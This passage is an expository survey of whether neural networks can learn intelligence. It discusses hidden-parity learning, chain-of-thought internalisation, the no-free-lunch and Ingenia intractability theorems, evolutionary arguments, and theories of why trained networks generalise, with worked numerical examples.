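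After learning with written steps, a network can learn to answer without them. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves this for a simplified one-layer transformer that first learns hidden parity with a full chain of thought. Training then removes steps from the beginning of the chain, a few at a time, until the model gives the answer directly. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a related result for a transformer with log₂ k layers, where k is the number of wired switches, so 1,024 switches take ten layers. It also proves that without supervision on the intermediate steps, no method that repeatedly updates a model using gradients of limited accuracy can, with polynomial resources, do noticeably better than guessing.

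In both cases, the final network computes parity in one pass. That setting existed all along, but direct training couldn't find it.

The help can be less than a full solution. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the model learns to predict the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. At each stage it passes an internal list of numbers forward as a "thought" for the next. Nobody specifies what the thoughts contain. In experiments, this worked substantially better than just ordering the data from easy to hard. But the model still receives correct answers to a sequence of easier problems, and somebody has to know which easier problems lead to the hard one.

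### Learning to track the cups

Tracking five cups is harder than parity in one respect, because a transformer probably can't do it for long sequences without a chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can find a one-layer transformer that does it with a chain of thought.

The experiment compares two tasks. In both, the model reads a list of actions and then writes the state after each one. In the cyclic task, each action moves a pointer a certain number of places around a dial, so exactly one action leads from any given position to any other. In the permutation task, each action rearranges a set of cups, and the model tracks a ball under one of them. With five cups, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move the ball from the first position to the second.

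At every step, the model must look up the current state and the next action, then combine them. Huang and colleagues first train the ReLU part of the network on one-step problems, where it learns the effect of each action. Then they freeze that part and train the attention on two-step problems, where the attention learns to find the right entries.

For the cyclic task, they prove that this is enough to solve much longer problems, up to length dᶜ, where d is the number of different symbols and c is a constant between 0 and 1. For the permutation task, they only prove that the model can solve problems twice as long as those it trained on. But it can then write solutions to those longer problems, train on its own solutions and double the length again. After about log d rounds, it reaches the longest problems the set-up allows.

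Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to distractors. In the permutation task, attention can land on the wrong action and still produce the right position, because many rearrangements move the ball in the same way. Training then does little to correct the mistake, so attention stays less focused, and a longer list spreads it out further. But the number of distractors can't fully explain their experiments, because the rates were similar in both tasks. One action in six is right by luck with their six-position dial, and one in five with their five cups. Their proof also shows that the permutation network weights the action much more heavily than the current state, which makes the two lookups harder to balance.

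The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. After training on problems with five steps, a one-layer transformer was almost perfectly accurate on cyclic problems with up to 160 steps, but it did much worse on long permutation problems. After three rounds of training on its own solutions to problems with 10, 20 and 40 steps, it did as well on permutation problems as it had on cyclic ones.

The theorem's assumptions make learning easier. The first stages of training supply the correct state after every step, and only two of the 25 blocks of the attention matrix can change. The result still goes beyond earlier proofs about learning chains of thought, which covered only tasks that a transformer can represent without a chain of thought.

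### Are ordinary skills more like parity or a staircase?

Hidden parity is an extreme case because knowing nine of the ten wired switches doesn't improve predictions at all. For most skills that people learn, partial knowledge helps somewhat. A language model that has learned only which words are common predicts text better than one that has learned nothing. Learning which words follow each other lowers the loss further, and so does learning grammar, and then facts about the world. *The staircase property* cites experiments in which networks trained on many real data sets first fitted a simple linear rule and then gradually refined it.

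Real inputs are also less evenly distributed than the switches in the parity problem. When each input is +1 with probability 50%, no single input covaries with the product x₁x₂x₃, so a network gets no partial credit for finding one of the relevant inputs. At 90%, each relevant input has a covariance of 0.23 with the product, and irrelevant inputs still have none. Even for a product of ten inputs, the covariance for relevant inputs is about 0.05, which is large enough to detect with a few thousand examples.

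Human writing contains many intermediate steps, in worked solutions and in textbooks that go from easy to hard, but it also leaves many out. A published proof rarely includes the failed attempts that led to it, and an experienced manager may be unable to explain a good decision. Reinforcement learning can search for the omitted steps, but only if the model sometimes succeeds by chance.

Nobody has measured anything like the leap for skills such as proving a new theorem or running a company, so comparing them to staircases is only a plausible analogy. People do acquire these skills, which is some evidence that a gradual route exists, because neither children nor evolution can search billions of combinations blindly. But the route may depend on experience that a particular training set lacks.

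A model may also reach a skill with a large leap indirectly. People can't spot ten wired switches among fifty by looking at examples, but they can work out which ones are wired once they have learned arithmetic, then algebra, and then a method for simultaneous equations. Similarly, a language model that has learned algebra from text can write a short program that finds the switches from 60 examples, even though training it on the switch examples by gradient descent would not have found them.

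## Arguments that learning intelligence is intractable, or must be possible

Some people think they can settle whether intelligence is learnable without measuring how hard it is to learn. Some use general theorems about learning to argue that it is intractable, while others argue that it must be possible because evolution has already produced intelligence once.

### No free lunch

The broadest theorem, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, applies to every learner, neural or not. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved that all learning algorithms have the same error rate on an unweighted average over all possible targets, provided the targets are noise-free and errors are counted only on inputs outside the training set.

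A small case can be proved using a lamp with two switches. The lamp can be on or off in each of the four switch settings, so there are 16 possible targets. A learner sees whether the lamp is on in three settings (both switches off, only the first on, only the second on) and has to predict whether it is on when both switches are on. Learner A predicts "on" if the lamp was on in any of the three examples, and otherwise "off". Learner B always predicts the opposite of A.

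The 16 targets form eight pairs, and the two targets in a pair differ only in the unseen setting. The learner sees the same examples for both, so it makes the same prediction and is right about exactly one. Every learner therefore predicts correctly for eight of the 16 targets. With more unseen inputs, the same pairing works for each of them.

The tie depends on including all 16 targets:

| Targets included | Number | A is right | B is right |
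|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Only those where turning a switch on never turns the lamp off | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, tests each one on data held back from training and keeps the best. Wolpert's theorem implies that keeping the method that does worst on that data works equally well on average over all possible targets. He also shows that low error on unseen inputs is not necessarily probable even when the training error is low, the training set is large and the learner has little capacity to fit arbitrary labels.

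The no-free-lunch theorem applies to people too, so if it ruled out intelligent networks, it would also rule out intelligent people. It matters little in practice because it averages equally over every possible world, and in nearly all of them the past doesn't help predict the future. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits can be compressed by more than ten bits, but ordinary software compresses English text to less than half its size.

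Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the learning problems people care about share much of their structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit that structure. They also cite universal learners, which prefer simple rules and need no other assumption to succeed on simple data.

Such a learner could give each rule a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the rule's shortest program, so that the weights add up to at most 1. For each input, it makes the prediction that has more total weight among the remaining rules, then discards every rule that was wrong. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the remaining weight. The true rule is never wrong and keeps its weight of 2^(−K), so the learner makes at most K mistakes. If the world followed a 1,000-bit rule, the learner would make at most 1,000 mistakes,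 however many inputs it saw.

Nobody could run this learner, because it would have to evaluate every possible program. The simplicity of a pattern limits how many examples a learner needs, but not how much computation. For example, a cipher and its secret key might fit in 10,000 bits, so the universal learner would make at most 10,000 mistakes in predicting the cipher's output, but if the cipher is secure, no feasible learner can predict its output better than chance.

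The argument that human tasks have structure answers Wolpert's theorem, but it doesn't show that intelligence is learnable. Networks would also have to favour that kind of structure, and gradient descent would have to find it with a feasible amount of computation. Networks that classify photographs show that this is true for photographs, but it is an extrapolation to assume the same of a task that no network has learned yet.

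### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating human-like AI by learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect samples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They call her problem AI-by-Learning:

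- She receives a size limit K and a way to sample from a distribution D of situations and human behaviours.
- She must find a program A, no longer than K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the behaviours that people might display in that situation. Random choice succeeds at a rate of |Bₛ|/|B|. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. If two of eight behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 25% of the time. For n = 100 and ε = 1/n², Dr. Ingenia needs only a program that succeeds 25.01% of the time, and her method doesn't have to find one on every attempt.

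The proof relies on a more artificial problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. The task is to determine whether some efficient program of size at most k predicts every label, or no program of that size beats 50% by more than a negligible amount, 1/2^(n^(1−δ)) for a constant δ between 0 and 1. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases look very different.

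Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the learning method samples from the source, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
2. Test the program it produces on new samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

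If a perfect predictor exists, at least some of the method's attempts will find a program that beats chance; otherwise there is no such program. So if AI-by-Learning had a fast solution, Perfect-vs-Chance would have one too, and most computer scientists believe Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody will build human-like AI this way in the next few decades, and that existing systems are "decoys" whose errors will remain enormous however much they improve. They add that learning one ability at a time can't help, because if engineers could also combine the abilities efficiently, they would have an efficient method for the whole problem, which the paper argues can't exist.

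### Which distribution?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of D changes during the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr. Ingenia's problem, but the proof lets it be any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample from. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on the strings in step 1, and then it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

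To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning these labels is intractable, although neural networks learned them years ago. It would also imply that learning whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255 is intractable.

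The theorem's low standard for success also means that it applies poorly to human behaviour. Suppose the behaviours are typed replies of up to 100 characters. Random strings are almost never human-like replies. A program that always answers "I'm not sure" gives a human-like reply to many questions, so it beats chance by a wide margin without learning anything. Human behaviour is therefore not one of the distributions that are hard to learn by the theorem's standard. A higher standard might still be out of reach, but showing that would need a different proof.

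According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and her co-authors stress that the distribution D isn't completely arbitrary, because an efficient program must be able to sample from it. He replies that this condition still allows distributions quite unlike human behaviour, such as ones full of strings that no person would write. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, summarised a talk in which van Rooij presented the result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That phrase is about the learner's models, so it doesn't address Guerzhoy's objection, which is about the data.

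A better defence would be that human behaviour includes functions that are hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable, which would include ciphers. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use paper, the data may include the intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. If the data leave out a cipher's secret key, predicting the output is impossible, but this is uninteresting because another person couldn't predict it either. The complicated algorithms that people do carry out probably exist as computer code, which could also be in the training data.

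Guerzhoy adds that any real learner has inductive biases, which may suit human behaviour even if a blind search would fail. He concedes that this is not directly a flaw in the proof. A theorem about the worst-case distribution covers every learner, whatever its biases, and those biases matter only once someone specifies the distribution the learner faces.

Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the real difficulty because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and an easy target. But they also let D be arbitrary, which can make the problem harder than the real one, so their result isn't a lower bound.

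*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, also published Guerzhoy's critique in 2026. In a workshop paper from the same year, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) writes that the proof does establish that, under standard assumptions, an efficient program can sample some functions that systems like language models can't learn.

Secure ciphers already imply a limit of this kind. Even if a suitable network exists and there is enough data, deep learning won't necessarily reach general intelligence, because training may still fail to find that network. But the theorem gives no reason to think that human behaviour is unlearnable, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it is learnable.

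### The argument from evolution

Genomes mutate at random, and mutations tend to spread when their carriers leave more descendants. This process has no foresight and calculates no gradients, but it produced the human brain. Supporters of the evolutionary argument, such as the philosopher David Chalmers, conclude that engineers should be able to produce intelligence too, since they can choose their goals and use better search methods.

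Guerzhoy uses evolution to argue against claims of intractability. He argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable for physical processes in general, then either P = NP, which would make many supposedly hard problems easy, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. These aren't quite the only possibilities, because intractability describes how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, and evolution had to solve the problem at only one size, with very large resources. Evolution also didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't directly contradict the Ingenia theorem.

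A deliberately high estimate of the computation evolution used starts with insects, about 10¹⁹ of which are alive at any time. If each has a million neurons, and each neuron performs 1,000 operations a second, a billion years of insect life comes to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek's largest V4 model would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, even if it had used every parameter for every token. Evolution's total is 10¹⁸ times larger, a gap of 60 doublings, which would take 120 years at the traditional Moore's law pace of one doubling every two years. According to the online reference page *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) similarly concludes that matching evolution's computation would take more than a century of Moore's law.

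Engineers may not need to match it, because most of those insects were under no pressure to become more intelligent, and because gradient descent gets far more information from each trial. Gradient descent calculates a slope for every parameter at once, whereas a search that can only change parameters and observe the result needs about a million trials to measure the slopes for a million parameters. But this advantage depends on having a loss whose slopes point toward a solution, and for hidden parity they don't.

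**Observer selection.** Shulman and Bostrom object that, however rarely intelligence evolves, anyone who asks about it lives on a planet where it did. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* similarly argues that every intelligent species would find in its past a long series of coincidences like the one that may lie behind human existence.

Suppose there are 10²² suitable planets. If intelligence evolves on one in ten, 10²¹ planets have observers, and if it evolves on one in 10²⁰, about 100 do. In both cases, all the observers see that intelligence evolved on their own planet. If only the proportion of observers who see this matters, seeing it is not evidence for either case. Some philosophers hold instead that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This principle, the self-indication assumption, would multiply the odds of the one-in-ten case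 by 10¹⁹. The strength of the evolutionary argument therefore depends partly on an unsettled question about probability.

Evidence from other animals is less affected by this problem, because people could have existed without clever octopuses. In a set of slides, Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all became intelligent after their lineages split from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. This suggests that their level of intelligence is relatively easy to reach from there, but the last step to human intelligence could still have been hard. The common ancestor may also have already had an unusually extensible brain, and it may be that observers can only descend from an ancestor like that.

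*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum discussion, describes how a single lucky step might fit into an otherwise gradual history. In this scenario, an "easy" part of the brain evolves by ordinary selection, alongside a rough mechanism that works for a narrow range of problems. Then, by luck, a much better mechanism replaces the rough one, and ordinary selection resumes. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, but if it did, the long record of gradual improvement in animals would be weak evidence of how hard the better mechanism is to find.

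The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each of which can hold two bits, so it contains at most about 750 megabytes. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take more than 100,000 times as much. Evolution therefore produced a compact set of instructions for growing a brain that learns, because the genome is too small to specify the strength of each synapse in an adult's brain.

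The closest equivalent to evolution in deep learning is the developers' search for architectures, training methods and data. A training run is more like one lifetime. So evolution's success shows that some search can find a good learner, but not that gradient descent is that learner, or that gradient descent can reach an adult's abilities from random weights. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens, about 300,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out everything the child sees and does, but suggests that evolution gave children something that an untrained transformer lacks.

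On the other hand, the genome's compactness is encouraging for engineers, because it limits how complicated the instructions for a good learner need to be. But it is risky to rely on this too much, since a short description can still be infeasible to find, as in the cipher example.

**Records of human thought.** Language models learn from an enormous collection of examples of intelligent behaviour, which evolution did not have. People spent thousands of years inventing arithmetic, algebra and the experimental method, and then wrote textbooks about them. A network that learns from those textbooks doesn't have to repeat the search that produced the ideas, or the evolution that produced their authors. The amount of computation evolution used is therefore a poor estimate of how much deep learning needs.

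Such records don't help in the worst case, because the Ingenia theorem holds even with unlimited perfect data. In other cases, their value depends on what they contain, and nobody has written down, for example, how a child's brain learns to recognise a face or form a new concept. Training on text may recover those processes indirectly, or it may produce only some of the behaviour they generate.

### What remains to be measured

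Satisfiability is the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. It is NP-complete, but Guerzhoy points out that it becomes easy when each condition involves only two variables. Software also solves many industrial instances with millions of variables, but fails on far smaller ones built from ciphers. NP-completeness is a worst-case result and doesn't identify which practical instances are hard, but engineers learn a good deal about this by running the software.

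Learning human abilities from the available data is also one specific problem, which could be easy despite the Ingenia theorem or hard despite the existence of human brains. To find out how hard it is, researchers have to train networks and measure how quickly their errors fall as data and computation grow, including on problems unlike those in the training data.

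## Why trained networks generalise

The random-label experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). They trained the same network on CIFAR10 once with the true labels and once with random ones. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and the network had 1.65 million parameters. Without any of the usual measures against memorising, the results were:

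| Labels | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 86% |
| Random | 100% | 10% |

Guessing would label 10% of CIFAR10 images correctly. The networks fitted the random labels without any change to the training settings. A larger network learned 95% of the random labels for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, with 1,000 possible classes. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

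To discourage memorising, developers often penalise large weights or train on randomly cropped copies of the images. The network got 89% of new images right with both measures and 86% with neither, so they help but don't explain most of its success.

### Why counting functions doesn't help

Classical learning theory counts the functions a learner could choose. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, use one of its standard results. If a learner fits all m training examples and chooses from |H| functions, then with probability 1 − δ

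error on new cases ≤ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/m

A bad function can fit m random examples only by luck. More examples make such luck rarer, but more functions give it more chances.

Zhang and colleagues' network has 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each, or 52.8 million bits in total, so it can compute at most 2 to the power of 52.8 million functions. The natural logarithm of that number is 36.6 million, and dividing it by the 50,000 training images gives an upper bound of 732 on the error rate. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative. Lowering it to 10% would take 366 million images.

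Counting more carefully can't solve this, because the class of functions and the number of images are the same in both rows of the table. Any bound that depends only on those two things must allow for the 90% error in the second row. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network restricted to simple functions could not have fitted the random labels, so training can't always be using a small, simple part of the class. An explanation has to depend on which function training produces from which data.

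### Double descent

In the standard textbook account, the error on new data falls as a model grows, then rises once the model is large enough to fit noise. In many experiments, the error then falls again as the model keeps growing. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made this "double descent" widely known in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back to 1989. The paper shows double descent in both an image-recognition network and a linear model.

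The error tends to peak where the model can only just fit the training data. Suppose a model has one weight w and outputs wx. Its only training example is x = 0.1, wrongly labelled 1 instead of 0. To fit that label, w has to be 10, so at x = 1 the output is 10 instead of 0. Now add a second weight and let the example's inputs be 0.1 and 1. Many pairs of weights fit the label, and the smallest is about (0.10, 0.99). With that pair, the output for the new input (1, 0.1) is only 0.2. The extra weight lets the model fit the wrong label without causing such large errors on other inputs.

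But the pair (10, 0) also fits the example, and it is as bad as before. So larger models do better only if something steers training towards the better fits.

Many language models have fewer parameters than training tokens. DeepSeek's largest V4 model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so it probably can't memorise its whole training text. We still need to explain why it succeeds on new text, but the number of parameters is a less obvious obstacle to an explanation than it was for networks trained on CIFAR10.

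### The implicit bias of gradient descent

In a linear model, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of some training inputs to the weights. In the two-weight example, training that starts at (0, 0) can only reach multiples of (0.1, 1), and the only one that fits is the small pair (0.10, 0.99). With more examples, the weights are a combination of the training inputs, w = Xᵀα, where each row of X is one input, and α solves

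XXᵀα = y

where y lists the labels. If the model can fit the data, this gives the smallest weights that do so. Nothing in the loss asks for small weights, so researchers call the preference an implicit bias.

Zhang and colleagues solved equations of this form for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and got only 1.2% of new digits wrong. A standard transformation of the images halved the error, but the size of the weights rose from 220 to 390. So the size of the weights is a poor guide to which of two models generalises better.

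Theorists have found other implicit biases. For example, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. But such results usually hold for one kind of loss and network. Madhow and Wang point out in *Deep lifts* (2026) that networks generalise with many losses and training methods, which makes a cause specific to one method less likely. The randomness of SGD doesn't seem essential either. Wilson cites experiments in which large image networks trained by gradient descent on the full data set did nearly as well as those trained by SGD.

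### Random settings favour simple functions

A network's architecture favours some functions even before training starts. If random parameter settings produced all 2¹²⁸ yes/no functions of seven on/off inputs equally often, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random settings and found some functions repeatedly. A curve fitted to their counts gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. It also implies that probabilities vary by 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can confirm only about the first ten.

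The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect the probability of a function f to obey

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, based on how well a compression algorithm can shorten the list of its 128 outputs.

The nine-parameter network helps show why. When negative input weights keep both of its hidden units at 0, the network's output is constant, whatever the exact values of those weights. Computing a more complicated table requires many parameters to have compatible values.

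None of this proves that the bias causes networks to generalise, so Mingard and colleagues tested this by weakening the bias. In networks with tanh activations, drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the bias by making complex functions more common. They trained networks with strong and weak biases on 64 of the 128 rows. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made significantly more errors on the other rows. A learner that chose at random among all functions that fitted the training rows did no better than guessing. On very complex targets, all of these learners did badly.

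Even the weakened network gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability fell only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), functions 20 bits more complex would together be about 1,000 times as likely. The published version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions with complexity.

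They found similar patterns on MNIST and CIFAR10, although those networks are too large for the full calculation. They think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases other than simplicity.

### Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

A preference for some functions can also improve the classical bound. Give every function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to at most 1. For errors between 0 and 1, with n independent examples and probability 1 − δ,

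error on new cases ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/2n)

Each function now has its own bound, which is tighter for functions with more weight. If shorter files get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the length in bits of the compressed network. For 50,000 images and δ = 5%, the formula gives:

| Network | Bits | Largest gap between training and new error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 million parameters, uncompressed | 52.8 million | No limit |
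| Any network that fits random labels | About 166,000 or more | No limit |
| A network that compresses to 2,000 bits | 2,000 | 12 percentage points |

The second row follows from the labels, because recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all must contain that information. So this bound does distinguish true labels from random ones, as long as networks trained on true labels compress well. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this approach in 2022 to prove, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6% of new CIFAR10 images.

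PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single function to a whole set of functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider all the settings that fit the training data. If P(U) is the probability that a random setting does so, and training picks among them in proportion to their probability, the average error ε on new cases satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1)

If one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random settings of a network's weights fits 10,000 examples, the error on new examples is at most 6.8%. A random setting would be far less likely to fit the same examples if their labels were random. In experiments with 10,000 images sorted into two groups, the estimated bound for one network was 13% on MNIST, where the actual error was 2%, and 49% on CIFAR10, where the actual error was 32%. The CIFAR10 bound is barely better than guessing, but the two bounds correctly rank the tasks by difficulty.

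**Language models.** These formulas don't apply directly to language models, because tokens in a text aren't independent and the usual loss has no upper limit. Wilson reports that Lotfi, Marc Finzi and their colleagues have adapted them and obtained non-vacuous bounds (ones strong enough to rule something out) for models with billions of parameters. A rough calculation suggests why this is possible. If tokens were independent and the loss had a fixed range, the gap for DeepSeek's model, with 1.6 trillion parameters at 16 bits each and 33 trillion tokens, would be at most 52% of that range. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits each would halve this limit to 26%.

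These bounds guarantee that a compressible network with low training error generalises, but they don't explain why training produces such networks. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks compress better than smaller ones after training, and he calls the reason an open question.

### Singular learning theory

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory that links simplicity to the shape of the low-loss regions in parameter space. It starts from Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. After n examples, the negative logarithm of a region's share, called its free energy, is about

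nL + λ log n

plus a term that is the same for every region. L is the lowest loss in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the standard gets stricter. The region with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability.

In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so the loss a² + b², which has two parameters, gives λ = 1. The loss a²b² also has two parameters but gives λ = ½. Over the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the first loss is below 0.0001 in 0.008% of the area. The second is below 0.0001 in 5.6% of it, because either parameter can vary freely while the other is near zero. Theorists call such parameter settings degenerate, and networks have many of them because their layers multiply weights together.

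Suppose one region has a loss of 0.101 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 100. With 100,000 examples, the simpler region's free energy is lower by about 940, but with ten million, the more accurate region's is lower by about 8,500. More data can therefore cause a sudden switch from a simple solution to a more complex one. Switches between solutions might help explain grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

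The formula describes Bayesian inference with a lot of data, so it applies to a trained network only to the extent that gradient descent behaves like Bayesian inference.

### Do the known tools suffice?

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". To show this, he fits data with a polynomial whose powers go up to 150, and penalises the coefficient wⱼ of xʲ by γʲwⱼ², where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on x but 1,024 on x¹⁰. The fitted polynomial is almost a line when the data lie on a line, but it uses the high powers to fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than today's networks, also reproduces Zhang and colleagues' results with partly randomised labels on CIFAR10. Wilson calls this kind of preference for simpler functions a soft inductive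 bias. The model can represent almost anything but uses complicated functions only when simpler ones do not fit the data.

Simon and colleagues hold that networks generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain. Wilson has a good answer to the claim that networks contradict learning theory, but he chose his polynomial's penalty himself, so he knows which functions it favours. Nobody chose which functions a network favours, and researchers don't agree on what they are.

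The usual measures of simplicity disagree with one another:

- Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights without changing the function still changes the size of the weights. It also changes how sharply the loss curves around the setting, which many researchers use as a measure of simplicity.
- A hidden parity of 50 switches has a very short description, since 50 bits are enough to list the wired switches. Gradient training still fails to find it, so training doesn't simply favour short programs.
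- In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a plain network with three layers of 512 units also fitted CIFAR10 perfectly, but it got only 52% of new images right, compared with 86% for the network designed for images. An adequate account would have to predict this difference.

Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which measure of complexity best captures real-world regularities. Without such a measure, theorists can say after training that a network found a simple solution, but they can't reliably predict which tasks it will generalise on.

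### Volume or path?

The volume hypothesis, which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, is that most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise, so gradient descent only needs to find one that fits. The alternative is that most of these settings generalise badly and the path of gradient descent leads to unusually good ones. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) says it is increasingly evident that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) behaves like uniform sampling from the settings that fit. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier seen close agreement between the two on a small network, but they had to use variants of SGD because plain SGD never fitted the data completely.

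Madhow and Wang prove that random choice can work well. They consider a network of width W and depth D whose parameters are a uniformly random choice among those that fit the data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could produce the correct answers, the error is at most about

wdWD/n

apart from logarithms and constants. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000. A bound based on the large network's own capacity would have roughly W²D², or 100 million. The small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, because many of the remaining weights can take almost any value without affecting the output.

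Experiments have given conflicting results. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and found in 2024 that the resulting networks generalised worse than ones trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used a method from molecular physics on larger data sets, and in many cases the typical network that fitted the data did as well as one trained with SGD, or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, and estimated how many settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. For their basic network on MNIST, the percentages of new digits classified correctly were:

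| Training images | Typical setting that fits | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data increase. It does shrink in percentage points, but the ratio of errors doesn't always fall. With 30 images, the typical setting makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many. On a second data set, of clothing, the ratio falls. The experiments therefore don't show whether the advantage would disappear with realistic amounts of data, and networks with continuous weights might behave differently.

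On hidden parity, gradient descent can find a solution that generalises worse than most settings that fit the same examples. A small network can compute hidden parity, so Madhow and Wang's theorem implies that, with a manageable number of examples, most settings that fit them also predict the lamp correctly on new ones. Gradient descent in a wide enough network can fit the same examples and still do no better than guessing on new ones. Picking at random among the settings that fit would usually work, but finding one by random search would take too long.

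For ordinary images, the architecture seems to account for much of the generalisation, since networks with randomly chosen weights that fit the training data do far better than chance on new images. Gradient descent improves on these random fits by an amount that depends on the task and the data.

### Simplicity and general intelligence

A bias towards simplicity removes the objection that a network large enough for general intelligence would only memorise its training data. But it doesn't imply that general intelligence is simple enough to learn. Much of what people know, such as names and irregular verbs, follows no short rule, and Mingard and colleagues note that too strong a preference for simplicity makes complex functions hard to find.

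The amount of data may not be the main obstacle. Suppose some function with a description as short as the human genome, at most six billion bits, could predict text as well as a person with a general understanding of the world. Under the same simplified assumptions as before, training on 33 trillion tokens would limit the gap between its training loss and its loss on new text to 0.8% of the loss's range. Training would still have to find that function, and the guarantee would cover only new text from the same source.

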